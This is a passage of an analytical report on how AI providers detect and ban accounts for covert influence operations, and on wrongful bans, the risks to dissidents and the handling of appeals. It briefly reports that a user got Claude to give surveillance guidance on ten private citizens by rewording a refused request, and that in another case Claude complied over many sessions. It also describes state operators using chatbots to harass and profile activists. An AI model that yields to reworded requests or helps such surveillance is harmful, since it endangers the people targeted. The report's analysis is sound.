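Below that level, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 34 percent, however much computing power the investigator has. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 200 needs a μ of about 0.2, while a group of 20 needs about 0.8. So a group the size of a small newsroom has to show a much stronger timing pattern than a troll farm before an investigator can distinguish it from coincidence by timing alone.

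The software returns a cluster anyway. When chance was defined to allow for people's usual hours, 51 of the data sets fell below the limit. A standard significance test still found an unusually dense cluster in 47 of them, but the cluster contained more of the operation's accounts than a random pick likely would in only 15. When Iannucci and colleagues pooled all the types of action, the median precision of the cluster was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the definition of chance. Most accounts in a typical cluster were therefore ordinary users, and they looked more synchronized than the real operation did.

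The methods have some value. The best single combination, which used reposts of the same post, reached a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. But the researchers suspect that the test is too easy, because the labelled operations are the ones a platform caught. They conclude that a dense cluster is not in itself evidence of coordination, which should worry anyone a provider has banned for belonging to one.

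Even correctly identified coordination is often harmless. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.5 million tweets from late 2023. The study linked accounts that shared the same hashtags, links, wording, images or retweeted accounts, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs, which left 541 accounts in 11 groups. It checked 191 of the groups' most amplified posts and found 12 that were misleading, all from three groups. The other eight groups were mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian mobilization. Some of those eight may still have contained fake accounts, since the study didn't check who ran them. But removing all 11 groups would have silenced a good deal of ordinary campaigning.

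All of these studies used Twitter data. An AI provider also has logins, payment records and prompts, which should help, as the work reports did in OpenAI's June case. But prompts can also mislead. If a charity gives 300 supporters the same template for writing to their representatives, the provider will see 300 accounts asking for slightly different versions of one political message.

Better detection would not have prevented the harm in Facebook's 2018 "Resisters" case, because Facebook had correctly identified the Page as fake. When Facebook deleted the Page's protest event a little over a week before the rally, the event's five legitimate co-hosts, whom it had not accused, also lost the listing and their easiest way to reach the people who had shown interest.

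Facebook might have answered that leaving the event up would have given the operators the street protest they wanted. That is a fair point if the protest depended on them. But if the five co-hosts would have gone ahead anyway, Facebook could have removed the fake Page and left the event to them, which would have dealt with the deception with less harm to the genuine organizers. AI providers will face the same choice when an operative shares a paid workspace with genuine colleagues, who would lose their files and conversations if the provider closed the whole workspace.

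### When a whole company loses access

On 17 April 2026, Pato Molina, an executive at the Argentine fintech company Belo, complained publicly that Anthropic had shut down the company's Claude accounts, more than 60 of them. According to the notice, reproduced in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic's automated systems had "detected a high volume of signals associated with your account" that violated its usage policy, and its team had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings". Anthropic did not name the rule or describe the signals, but it offered an online form for appeals. Staff lost their conversation histories and the integrations they relied on for daily work.

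Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The article added that it was unclear whether Anthropic acted on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. Molina wrote that "apparently, it was a false positive".

The Belo ban is useful here because banned customers rarely publish the notice they receive, and because Anthropic used the same two stages as in the illustrative example, an automatic flag and then a human check. If the ban was a mistake, neither stage caught it. The ban was not for influence operations, and nothing in Anthropic's notice, Molina's posts or the press coverage suggests that anyone suspected Belo of propaganda.

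It is not certain that the ban was a false positive. Molina used that phrase, but with an "apparently" attached, and Tom's Hardware repeated it as the only apparent justification for the restoration. *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, treated the restoration as confirming a malfunction, though its text is AI-generated and the OECD does not present it as its official view. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article suggested that one employee might really have asked Claude something alarming. In that case, the flag would have been correct for that employee, and the mistake would have been banning everyone else.

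Genuine users can be banned because their accounts are linked to a violator's. Suppose one of an organization's 60 employees breaks a rule. Closing that employee's account is correct, but if the provider closes all 60 accounts, only one of the bans is correct, a precision under 2 percent. Better classifiers wouldn't help, because the error comes from deciding that colleagues share the blame.

An anonymous poster described a second case in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme). One Monday morning, about 70 people at an agricultural technology company received emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email looked like a personal ban, so the poster searched their own recent conversations for a cause before learning from colleagues that the whole company was affected. The administrators had received no warning. A day and a half after filling in the form, the company had heard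 nothing. Employees could only guess whether conversations about fertilizer or GPS satellites had caused the suspensions.

The company also paid separately for API access, which kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it after the suspension. The administrators could not check usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. If Anthropic had judged the company itself to be dangerous, it would presumably have closed the API account too, so it looks more as if the ban spread through whatever linked one group of accounts. This is a single first-person report with no known outcome, so it can't support much more than that. Replies to Molina's posts include a few similar complaints, with even less detail.

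A provider may ban a whole organization because the organization is itself the operation, as the International Burke Institute seems to have been, or because a banned operative with 60 colleagues could borrow their logins. Even so, if the organization is an established business with a named administrator, the provider could first suspend the one account, ask the administrator about it, and extend the ban if the answer is unsatisfactory. If the organization really is a front, this would give it a few more days to operate.

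In influence cases, investigators rely heavily on links between accounts because they are trying to find everyone who works for the same operator. A shared office network, payment card or document can be good evidence that two people know each other, but it is much weaker evidence that one knows what the other is doing.

### When people do not know whom they are working for

OpenAI's October 2026 case shows how wide that gap can be. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian half of the case "Dark Clark", apparently after a fake persona named "Mia Clark". The operators seem to have used this persona to control the Social Research Center, which publicly described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

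The people it recruited there interviewed experts and wrote reports, and much of what the center published seems to have been their own research, not AI text. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as concluding that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". According to NPR, OpenAI compared the scheme with a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that had posed as an independent news outlet.

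The finding of good faith seems to depend at least partly on the operators' own internal reports, which they wrote with ChatGPT and which OpenAI warns against taking at face value. In them, the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. They had less reason to lie about their staff's ignorance, though they could have done so to boast about how well they had hidden themselves. The finding is probably correct, so OpenAI's wording ("the available evidence suggests") is about right.

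Neither Antoniuk nor NPR reports that OpenAI banned any of the center's employees. But if one had used ChatGPT to tidy up a report before handing it in, an investigator would have found that text from the employee's account had appeared on the website of a Russian front. In the June investigation, a match of that kind was among the strongest evidence OpenAI had. The investigator would have had every fact right but would have been wrong to conclude that the employee was an operative.

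The employee might not have broken the rules either. Anthropic's policy forbids users to "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content, and nobody can intentionally conceal a sponsor they don't know about. A provider trying to stop the operation will reasonably want to stop the employee's output too, but it could do so by telling them what it has found and letting them keep the account. The warning might reach the operators, but it would reveal little once the provider has banned them and published a report, as OpenAI did here.

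A mistaken ban can have consequences beyond the loss of an account. OpenAI gave information about both October cases to the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny. Whether OpenAI included the employees' names is not public. For a researcher in Lima or Buenos Aires, a line in a police file about working for Russian intelligence could matter much more than losing ChatGPT.

Editors can also be unwitting participants. The Iranian operators in the same case invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. NPR reports that the UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them and has since taken down the author pages. If an editor there had pasted one of the submissions into ChatGPT to shorten it, both the editor's and the operator's accounts would have contained the same propaganda. An investigator searching for that text would have found both accounts and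 would have needed to notice that the editor had only received the article.

### Whether it has happened to anyone

None of the documented wrongful bans by AI providers appears to have been for influence operations. The company-wide bans at Belo and the agricultural firm were for other reasons, or for reasons Anthropic did not state. The Burke Institute's denial is the closest thing to a dispute, but the evidence that the institute was a sham held up well when journalists checked it.

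This is reassuring only if a wrongful ban would probably have come to light, and it probably would not have. A notice like Belo's does not name the rule involved, so someone wrongly suspected of working for a foreign government might never find out what the suspicion was. Belo also had 60 staff and an executive with an audience, and the accusation against it was not embarrassing. A freelance translator would have more trouble getting attention, and might not want to say publicly that an AI company had taken them for a propagandist. Published appeal figures also leave out everyone who gave up.

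Silence about mistaken bans is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because it would be almost as likely if providers wrongly banned several hundred genuine users a year as if they banned none. A provider could offer better evidence by publishing how many accounts it banned for influence operations in a given period and how many of those bans it later reversed.

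## Why journalists and activists in repressive states are at higher risk

An Iranian reporter who writes about the security services has good reasons to hide their location, name and phone number, which are the same details an Iranian propagandist hides when posing as an American columnist. The signals that providers have published often detect this kind of concealment, so mistaken bans are probably more common among people who have to hide their identity or location.

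In October 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that much threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. These tasks are much of what a small exiled newsroom wants from a chatbot.

### Protective habits and published signals

| Habit | Why a person at risk adopts it | Similar behavior in published cases |
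|---|---|---|
| Connecting through a VPN | The state blocks the service or records who visits it | Chinese, Russian and Iranian operators all did so |
| Using a foreign or borrowed phone number | The state can trace or cut off a local one | Iranian propagandists verified Claude accounts this way |
| Writing under a pseudonym | Arrest, or pressure on relatives | Invented journalists and personas |
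| Sharing a login or device | Cost, and fewer names on record | An Iranian exile network shared one AI agent |
| Paying with someone else's card | No usable card, or fear of a payment trail | Meta cited the currencies that paid for the Burke Institute's ads |
| Posting one message in several languages | Readers at home and abroad | Chinese and Iranian campaigns ran in many languages |

Payment is the weakest match, because a currency identifies someone less precisely than a cardholder's name does. Phone numbers are a closer match. Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service* describes how Iranian authorities disconnect the SIM cards of journalists, activists, academics and ordinary users who criticize the state online. One X user, Foad Ahmadi, also lost access to online banking and ride-hailing apps. Anyone who expects to be disconnected has reason to register accounts with a relative's foreign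 number.

Getting the SIM card back can create a worse problem. Ali Akbar Gorji, a law professor in Tehran, had to delete critical posts, and Radio Farda learned that officials had told him to post up to 20 times in support of the state. If someone in this position asked a chatbot for 20 short pro-government posts, each worded differently, the request would look very much like a paid propagandist's.

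Activists also receive advice to stay anonymous. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) recommends Maple AI, an encrypted chatbot service that allows anonymous accounts, and describes bitcoin tools that could pay for a VPN or a translation without revealing the payer. The advice is sensible, given that the newsletter also reports a hacking campaign, linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, against people who were documenting the killing of protesters in January 2026. The hackers disguised their malware as forensic reports and lists of the dead.

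Exiles can also show another suspicious signal, a mismatch between language and location. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that accounts writing for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy came from mainland China, partly because they prompted in Simplified characters instead of the Traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. This was a reasonable inference about those accounts, which were also drafting emails to US officials that resembled social engineering attempts. But a mainland lawyer who has fled to Toronto will still write in Simplified characters, and may keep Beijing hours to talk to sources.

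Shared network addresses are also risky evidence. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit node (the server from which a VPN's traffic reaches the open internet) in two operations linked to Chinese security bodies. It had much more evidence than the address in both cases, since the users had its model write surveillance reports. But any paying customer can use a commercial node, and the few VPNs that get through China's firewall presumably attract both police and dissidents. If, hypothetically, 2,000 people used that node in a month and ten of them worked for the police, a match on the address alone would be wrong 199 times out of 200.

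The overlap matters more when a provider automates its search. After several of its 2026 cases, Anthropic built detections from the operators' "behavioral signatures" to catch similar activity. An investigator who reads the conversations can see that a VPN user is a reporter, but a program that matches habits might miss that. Anthropic has good reason to keep the signatures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include common protective habits.

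### Breaking the rules by logging in

OpenAI bars users in China and Russia, and Anthropic blocks users in Iran. These rules apply equally to dissidents, police officers and students, any of whom can lose an account just for logging in from one of those countries.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic extended its restrictions to foreign subsidiaries because authoritarian governments can compel the firms they control to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries elsewhere to get around the earlier rule. This reasoning is about companies and doesn't fit a lone dissident well. The rule might also catch groups it wasn't meant for, such as an exiled media outlet in Vilnius whose majority owner on paper is still a company in Moscow.

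However, an exemption for dissidents would be difficult to run. Police contractors would claim to be dissidents, and a provider that demanded proof would hold a list of real dissidents that security services would want to steal. This makes it hard to fault providers for having a general rule.

A provider that can prove someone used its service from an unsupported region may never have to establish deception, and a wrongly accused user in Tehran can't explain using a VPN without admitting to the breach. A provider could keep the two grounds separate in its records and in anything it tells other companies, because "unsupported region" is accurate and does the user limited harm, while "influence operation" could follow them for years.

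### Could a provider tell a real freelancer from a "Bogus Byline"?

OpenAI's October 2026 report calls the Iranian operation behind the seven invented journalists "Bogus Bylines". The articles OpenAI found under their names appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the operators gave ChatGPT an English draft, asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines, approved the revisions and then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for "Michael Harrison", one of the seven.

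A column by another, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, thought the column suitable for the paper's readers and did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice had not known who Hoskins was either.

Mina points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI rated the operation's impact four out of six because it got articles into established outlets. That is a good reason to look for such operations, but doing so means investigating people who pitch articles under names that aren't theirs. A real journalist in Tehran who sells opinion pieces abroad under a pseudonym would have many of the same traits.

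| Trait of the operation | Would a real pseudonymous freelancer share it? |
|---|---|
| Persian prompts through a VPN | Yes |
| Fitting an English draft to an outlet's guidelines | Yes |
| Asking for a covering email to an editor | Yes |
| A false name, with social media accounts to match | Often |
| A false nationality and career | Sometimes, though an editor may want the piece because its author is in Iran |
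| Seven names | Rarely |
| Batches of political comments in two languages | Rarely |
| Internal reports on the work | Hardly ever |

The first four rows are almost worthless as evidence of an operation. The last three provide most of the evidence, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found the batches of comments and the internal reports. A provider that waited for evidence like this before alleging an influence operation would rarely accuse a real freelancer.

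Evidence from outside ChatGPT needs careful handling. Hoskins's social media accounts showed signs of activity from Iran, which disproved the claim that Hoskins was an American freelancer. The same data would expose a frightened Iranian who had invented a similar biography. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. But there must be hundreds of real Michael Harrisons, so the name is useful only alongside other matches.

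Anthropic's rule against fake personas that mislead people about where a message comes from could, read literally, cover the freelancer's invented nationality. A real pseudonymous journalist probably differs from a fake one mainly in being known to someone independent, often an editor, former colleague or press freedom group. A provider can't see this in the account, so it would have to ask for a referee and contact that person independently, because an operation that invented seven journalists could also invent an editor.

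### Tunisia, 2020

The closest social media precedent is from Tunisia, where activists, journalists and artists found in late May 2020 that Facebook had disabled their accounts. According to press reports, up to 60 accounts were affected, including that of the commentator Haythem El Mekki. Facebook said that a technical error had removed a small number of accounts and that it had restored them.

In early June, Facebook announced that it had removed more than 900 accounts, Pages and groups from a network it linked to URéputation, a Tunisian communications firm. The network's operators had posed as local people and independent news outlets in French-speaking African countries.

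The dates suggest that Facebook's search for URéputation accounts may have also caught activists from the same country. Facebook's explanation did not connect the two, and the "technical error" could have been either a mistaken link between accounts or an unrelated software bug. The case is therefore good evidence that activists can lose accounts by mistake around the time of a takedown, but only suggestive evidence that the takedown was the cause.

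### Getting an activist banned on purpose

Some people try to cause mistaken bans. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked it to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports described dozens of tactics against critics, including abusive reporting of dissidents' social media accounts, forged documents and the impersonation of US officials. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these tactics.

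Anthropic banned a China-based operator who was planning a similar campaign against Uyghur journalists abroad, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*. The plan combined mass reporting with bot accounts and an effort to discredit the journalists as a foreign front. A ban for covert influence implies roughly the same thing about a person. Both cases are good evidence that state-linked operators use or plan false reporting, but neither report measures how often it deceives platforms.

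Strangers can't easily mass-report a ChatGPT or Claude account because they can't see it, so an attacker would do better to send the provider a tip. Providers act on outside tips. Anthropic began investigating a pro-Russian network in the Central African Republic after hearing from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which researches Russian influence. Anthropic also found that a Turkish company's election platform had produced dossiers of invented allegations against a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups.

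I know of no case of someone using a forged dossier to get an activist banned by an AI provider, and a provider would investigate before acting, as Anthropic did after the tip. But an activist's protective habits would make a forgery more convincing. If a dossier accused an exile of being a covert operative, an investigator who opened the exile's account would find a VPN, a borrowed phone number, a pseudonym and political posts in three languages. These would seem to confirm the accusation, although a genuine exile would be just as likely to have them.

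### The activists whom bans protect

Many of the people providers ban are working against activists. Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li", runs an X account that collects protest footage and censored news from China. According to OpenAI, users in the Data Center Bandwagon cluster asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and for short insults to post at the account. ChatGPT refused to write the insults. The cluster also tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. OpenAI had reported in February that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement was harassing Li, and Anthropic found that an operation involving a municipal cyber police unit was watching Li's account.

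Another operator, linked to a local Chinese state security bureau, asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A different user got it to name ten private citizens for what the security services call "control", which includes coercive summonses and close monitoring. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, one of which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. A provider that hesitated to ban such users would harm the people on their lists.

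The models' refusals are not enough by themselves. In the case of the ten citizens, Claude first refused to produce a report, but the user got the guidance by rewording the request. In another of the linked cases, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it.

Bans also have limited effect on state operators. ChatGPT refused to help the law enforcement user plan an operation against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the operation went ahead anyway. Chinese operators also run Chinese AI models on their own equipment. Those models are a poor alternative for dissidents, because research cited in the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter found that some are trained to present China's human rights record favorably. A mistaken ban may therefore harm a Chinese dissident more than a correct ban hinders the police. Activists with the equipment and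 some technical skill can reduce this disadvantage by running open models from other countries on their own computers.

The two kinds of protection conflict less than they might seem to. The evidence against the people harassing Li was mostly their requests and the work reports they wrote, and few activists would ask for or write anything similar. The cases described here would still be strong if providers almost entirely ignored VPNs and borrowed phone numbers when deciding whether someone is an operative.

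### Who can vouch for a banned activist

Access Now, a digital rights organization, runs a free, 24-hour Digital Security Helpline for activists, journalists and civil society groups. Among other things, it helps people who have lost accounts, sometimes by contacting the platform directly. Meta has a more formal channel, its Trusted Partner program, which lets several hundred organizations report harmful content and threats to users. Such channels can be slow. Internews, a media-support organization that took part in the program, found in a 2023 review that some partners waited months for a reply.

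Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a comparable channel for users they have banned. Civil society groups can help get an account closed, as the tip about the Central African Republic shows, but they have no advertised way to tell a provider that it has banned a genuine colleague.

A helpline could vouch for a banned activist without giving the provider the activist's name. It would check who the person was and tell the provider only that it knew the holder of a particular account. There would probably be few cases, since influence operations make up a small part of enforcement. The main weakness is that helplines know some communities much better than others, so a blogger in a provincial town with no contacts abroad might find nobody to vouch for them. Helplines can also be deceived, and a provider would still need to weigh a helpline's word against strong evidence.

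### A newsroom with one login

A hypothetical newsroom of eight Iranians has three staff in Berlin, four in Istanbul and one contributor in Tehran. They share one paid AI account to save money. A donor's card pays for it, and its phone number belongs to someone's cousin in Dubai. The staff write prompts in Persian and publish in Persian, English and German, often under pseudonyms. The account's saved instructions list approved sources and words to avoid, including the names of people who could be arrested. An editor checks every article.

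Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a similar case. The company banned a network that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the group's political wing. Their shared AI agent stored banned words, approved sources and account management rules, and their work went through correctors, managers and a committee. Most of these practices are also normal in a careful newsroom.

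Other evidence was much more damaging. The network had the agent copy a real activist's style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and then talk to the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an agent. It also made AI-generated avatars that passed for ordinary Iranians and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The invented newsroom does not impersonate anyone, but it might well keep a list of political prisoners with their cities, ages, jobs and dates of arrest. An investigator would have to read enough to see that the list was for reporting on prisoners and not for manipulating them.

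Suppose the investigator concludes that the newsroom is genuine. One evening the Tehran contributor's VPN fails, and the provider records one login from an Iranian address. That login does violate the provider's regional restrictions, so the provider closes the account, and all eight people who use it lose their drafts and saved work.

Separate accounts would let the provider close only one, but they would also create a record pointing to the person in Tehran, who is in the most danger if that record leaks or the provider shares it. The contributor would be safer sending drafts to Berlin by encrypted message and never logging in, which is slower but avoids the breach. The newsroom could also register the account in its legal name, list an editor to answer questions, say on its website that some bylines are pseudonyms, and keep copies of its work elsewhere. It should also contact a helpline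 in advance.

The provider could write to the registered editor before closing the account, and keep watching what the newsroom wrote while it waited for an answer.

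## What a banned user is told and how the provider handles an appeal

Suppose the provider closes the Iranian newsroom's account without first writing to the editor in Berlin, who has articles to publish that evening and can't log in. What the editor can find out and whom they can ask depend a good deal on which company closed the account.

### The notice

A banned OpenAI user who tries to log in sees the same error message as someone who deleted their own account. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* advises both groups to look for an email, including in the spam folder.

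The ban email may not tell the user much. *Account Deactivated* (2026), a July post on OpenAI's community forum, describes an email that reported activity OpenAI did not permit, gave an organization ID and ended access immediately. The user could not tell what the activity was. OpenAI gave other users more detail. In October, it told a security researcher who posts as log4j that the ground was "Cyber Abuse", and in November it told a subscriber that their account was linked to one it had already banned. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), an article in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that some users who lost accounts in November, a few of them paying $200 a month, said they received no notice.

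OpenAI promises banned users very little explanation. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says "we may notify you with details and reasons for our decision". The company's help page lists common violations, and the closest to covert influence is "Deceptive behavior and scams". An exile whom OpenAI mistook for a propagandist might therefore get the same label as someone running a fake investment scheme.

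OpenAI warns some users before banning them. An automated system counts each account's violations and sends messages about possible termination, and OpenAI indicates that a warning may identify the policy concerned. These warnings help people whose prompts keep triggering a filter, but they probably do little for someone suspected of influence work, because the individual prompts are mostly harmless and investigators tend to ban a whole cluster of accounts at once.

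Anthropic's notice to the Argentine company Belo mentioned "signals" but did not name a rule. Anthropic's appeals page lists three possible grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. An editor who knew which of these applied would know whether to explain the newsroom's pseudonyms or its contributor in Tehran.

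Anthropic does better on access after the ban. A banned user can still log in to claude.ai and see a screen with the appeal form, a data export and account deletion. If Anthropic has paused an organization but has no complaint against the individual member, the screen lists the organization and has a button for requesting a review. With a screen like that, the agricultural company's employees would not have had to search through their own chats.

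### The appeal form and the person who reads it

OpenAI asks users to appeal through the link in the email, or through a web form if they can't open the email. It requests the user and organization IDs, "any relevant context", and, where they apply, the dates of a suspected break-in and details of unauthorized card charges. Most of this suits someone whose account was hacked. But someone accused of deception has to show who they are, and only the request for context gives them a place to do that.

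The editor would do best to include in the first message the newsroom's legal name, links to its work, the reason some bylines are false, and the name of an independent person who can vouch for it. But without a stated reason for the ban, the editor has to guess at the accusation, and a wrong guess can do harm. For example, an editor who explains the VPN might reveal a breach of the regional rules that the provider hadn't noticed.

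OpenAI said in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. Some users doubt it. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) quotes a customer of about four years who said OpenAI rejected their first appeal within minutes and a second, more detailed one in about a minute. "That's too fast for anyone to have read ..." the customer wrote. These complaints are unverified, and a reviewer who had just examined a whole group of accounts could decide one appeal quickly. But nobody can weigh new information about a stranger's identity in a minute. If the timing is right, either OpenAI's practice has changed since 2024 or humans now do very little of the review.

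Anthropic's Safeguards team handles appeals, and it also designs and runs the detection that leads to bans. The fourth test for a fair ban requires a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. A different member of the team may well review each appeal, but Anthropic doesn't promise this on its appeals page.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to a deadline. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page gives a target of ten business days for appeals and complaints, or longer for complex cases, while its general help page offers only "as promptly as possible". Anthropic currently warns that replies are slower than normal. Ten business days is reasonable for a hard case, but it is a long time for a newsroom to wait.

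If the appeal fails, the user may learn nothing further. In the June thread *Account Deactivated* (not the July post of the same title), rvarella reported an automated rejection. A support employee suggested appealing again, but the system would not allow it. The employee then wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the outcome stood, and that OpenAI could not provide "any additional information regarding the enforcement decision". Anthropic has also called its appeal decisions "final", according to Russian press coverage, cited by VPNLab.io, about users who had reached Claude through a VPN.

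A banned user may still be able to recover their work. Anthropic lets all banned users export data themselves, but it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. OpenAI's ordinary export requires logging in, so the support employee directed rvarella to the company's Privacy Portal. VPNLab.io found no confirmation in the help center that the portal works for deactivated accounts. Drafts and source notes may matter more to a newsroom than the subscription, and there is little reason to withhold people's own uploads while an appeal is pending.

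### Google and Midjourney

Google publishes less information that would help a banned Gemini user. Its EU transparency report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, so it has no figures for the Gemini app. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), a Chinese business report from 第一财经, mentions that Google banned several hundred paying subscribers for using the third-party tool OpenClaw. Google's stated reason was "malicious use" that had degraded the service.

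*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared seven AI companies and found evidence of an appeals process, as of early 2024, only at OpenAI, Midjourney and a smaller company, Inflection. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning or justification after he showed that its model could reproduce copyrighted images, costing him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

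Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic in March 2024. By the second half of that year, Anthropic was receiving tens of thousands of appeals.

### What Anthropic's numbers can show

Anthropic is unusual in publishing worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversed bans, which it has done for four half-year periods.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturn rate (overturns ÷ appeals) | Overturns ÷ bans |
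|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1m | 36k | 1.5k | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690k | 35k | 1.0k | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45m | 52k | 1.7k | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4m | 398k | 42k | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the last row, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold in six months, but overturns rose about 25-fold, so the overturn rate went from 3.3 to 10.6 percent. Anthropic gives no explanation alongside the figures. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient. One bad batch of bans could also have produced thousands of overturns. The 10.6 percent rate may be too low, because some June appeals were presumably still undecided when the period closed.

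The earlier rows are also not strictly comparable with the later ones. Anthropic described enforcement against violations of the usage policy in its 2025 pages, and from January 2026 it also listed its terms of service and its policy on supported regions.

Neither of the last two columns gives Anthropic's false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine users it wrongly bans. Calculating that rate requires a count of genuine users, which these pages don't include. The columns also don't give the share of bans that were mistaken.

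The 0.37 percent is probably too low for that purpose, because about 96 percent of banned users never appealed and nobody rechecked their cases. Most of those accounts were probably fraudulent or bulk-registered. Automated sign-ups and stricter regional enforcement explain an eightfold rise in bans in half a year better than a matching rise in customer misconduct does. A spammer who loses one of 500 accounts opens another and doesn't appeal. Large numbers of correct bans like these keep the overall share of reversals small, whatever the share among genuine users.

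The 10.6 percent has the opposite problem. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, so appellants are likely to include an unusually large share of mistaken bans. But reviewers can also uphold a mistaken ban, which no column would show. Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months if the rate among appellants applied to everyone banned, and 42,000 if every mistaken ban led to a successful appeal, but both assumptions are implausible.

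These figures are little help in assessing bans for influence operations, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. Suppose it banned 1,000 accounts for influence work in the first half of 2026 and 300 belonged to genuine users. That would be a terrible error rate, but even if all 300 had won their appeals, they would be too few to change the rounded total of 42,000 overturns. Anthropic could report these cases separately without giving influence operators anything they could use.

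### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended a number of accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's public status log, lists the incident's severity as "None". OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm and almost two hours later acknowledged that "an issue" had caused incorrect suspensions. By 4:09 pm it had restored access and emailed the affected users about their accounts and subscriptions.

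This quick repair shows that a provider can reverse a mass mistake in an afternoon once it accepts that the mistake is its own. But some users believed that OpenAI had overlooked them. *Account Suspension Appeal*, a forum post by a computer science student, describes a ban on the same day, followed by days of unanswered emails. rvarella was also banned on 5 June. The support employee confirmed the known error, checked the case and left the ban in place.

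OpenAI may have been right about rvarella. It presumably also banned people for real violations that day, and some of them would have blamed the bug. But an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was right to refuse the appeal or had made a second mistake. Neither could rvarella, who asked how to disprove an accusation nobody had explained. Even a one-line reason would have helped by showing that OpenAI had a ground for the ban apart from the bug.

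A bug is the easiest kind of error for a provider to notice because many people complain within the same hour. It is harder to notice that an investigator has wrongly placed a translator in a cluster, because only the translator complains.

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about how often it reverses its decisions. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives exact counts of government requests for user data, such as 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, but no worldwide totals for bans or appeals. OpenAI does report data on complaints in the EU, as the law there requires. Its suspension figures include warnings, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

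### Would reasons teach operators how to hide?

Providers' main argument for telling banned users so little is that people who do run coordinated campaigns read the notices too. This is a good argument, because if Anthropic had told the Chinese operators who shared a VPN exit node that the node had exposed them, they could have switched to another for a few dollars, and Anthropic would have lost a useful lead.

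How well this justifies silence depends on how much the provider would disclose. The table shows four levels of disclosure, with invented wording for a freelance translator whose text appeared on a covert operation's site.

| Level | What the translator receives | What a real operator would learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | "We have deactivated your account." | That the provider caught this account |
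| Policy category | "We closed your account under our rule against deceptive campaigns." | That the provider suspects propaganda and not, for example, payment fraud |
| Summary of grounds | "Text from your account appeared on a website that we believe hides who runs it." | Which part of the operation was exposed |
| Evidence | The text, the site's address, login records and the other accounts in the cluster | Much of what it needs to avoid detection next time |

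Telling banned users nothing protects detection methods less than it seems to, because an operator with 30 accounts can vary one habit in each and see which ones survive. The translator has only one account and can't run that experiment. Silence therefore harms the genuine user more than the operator, who already knows what the accounts were for.

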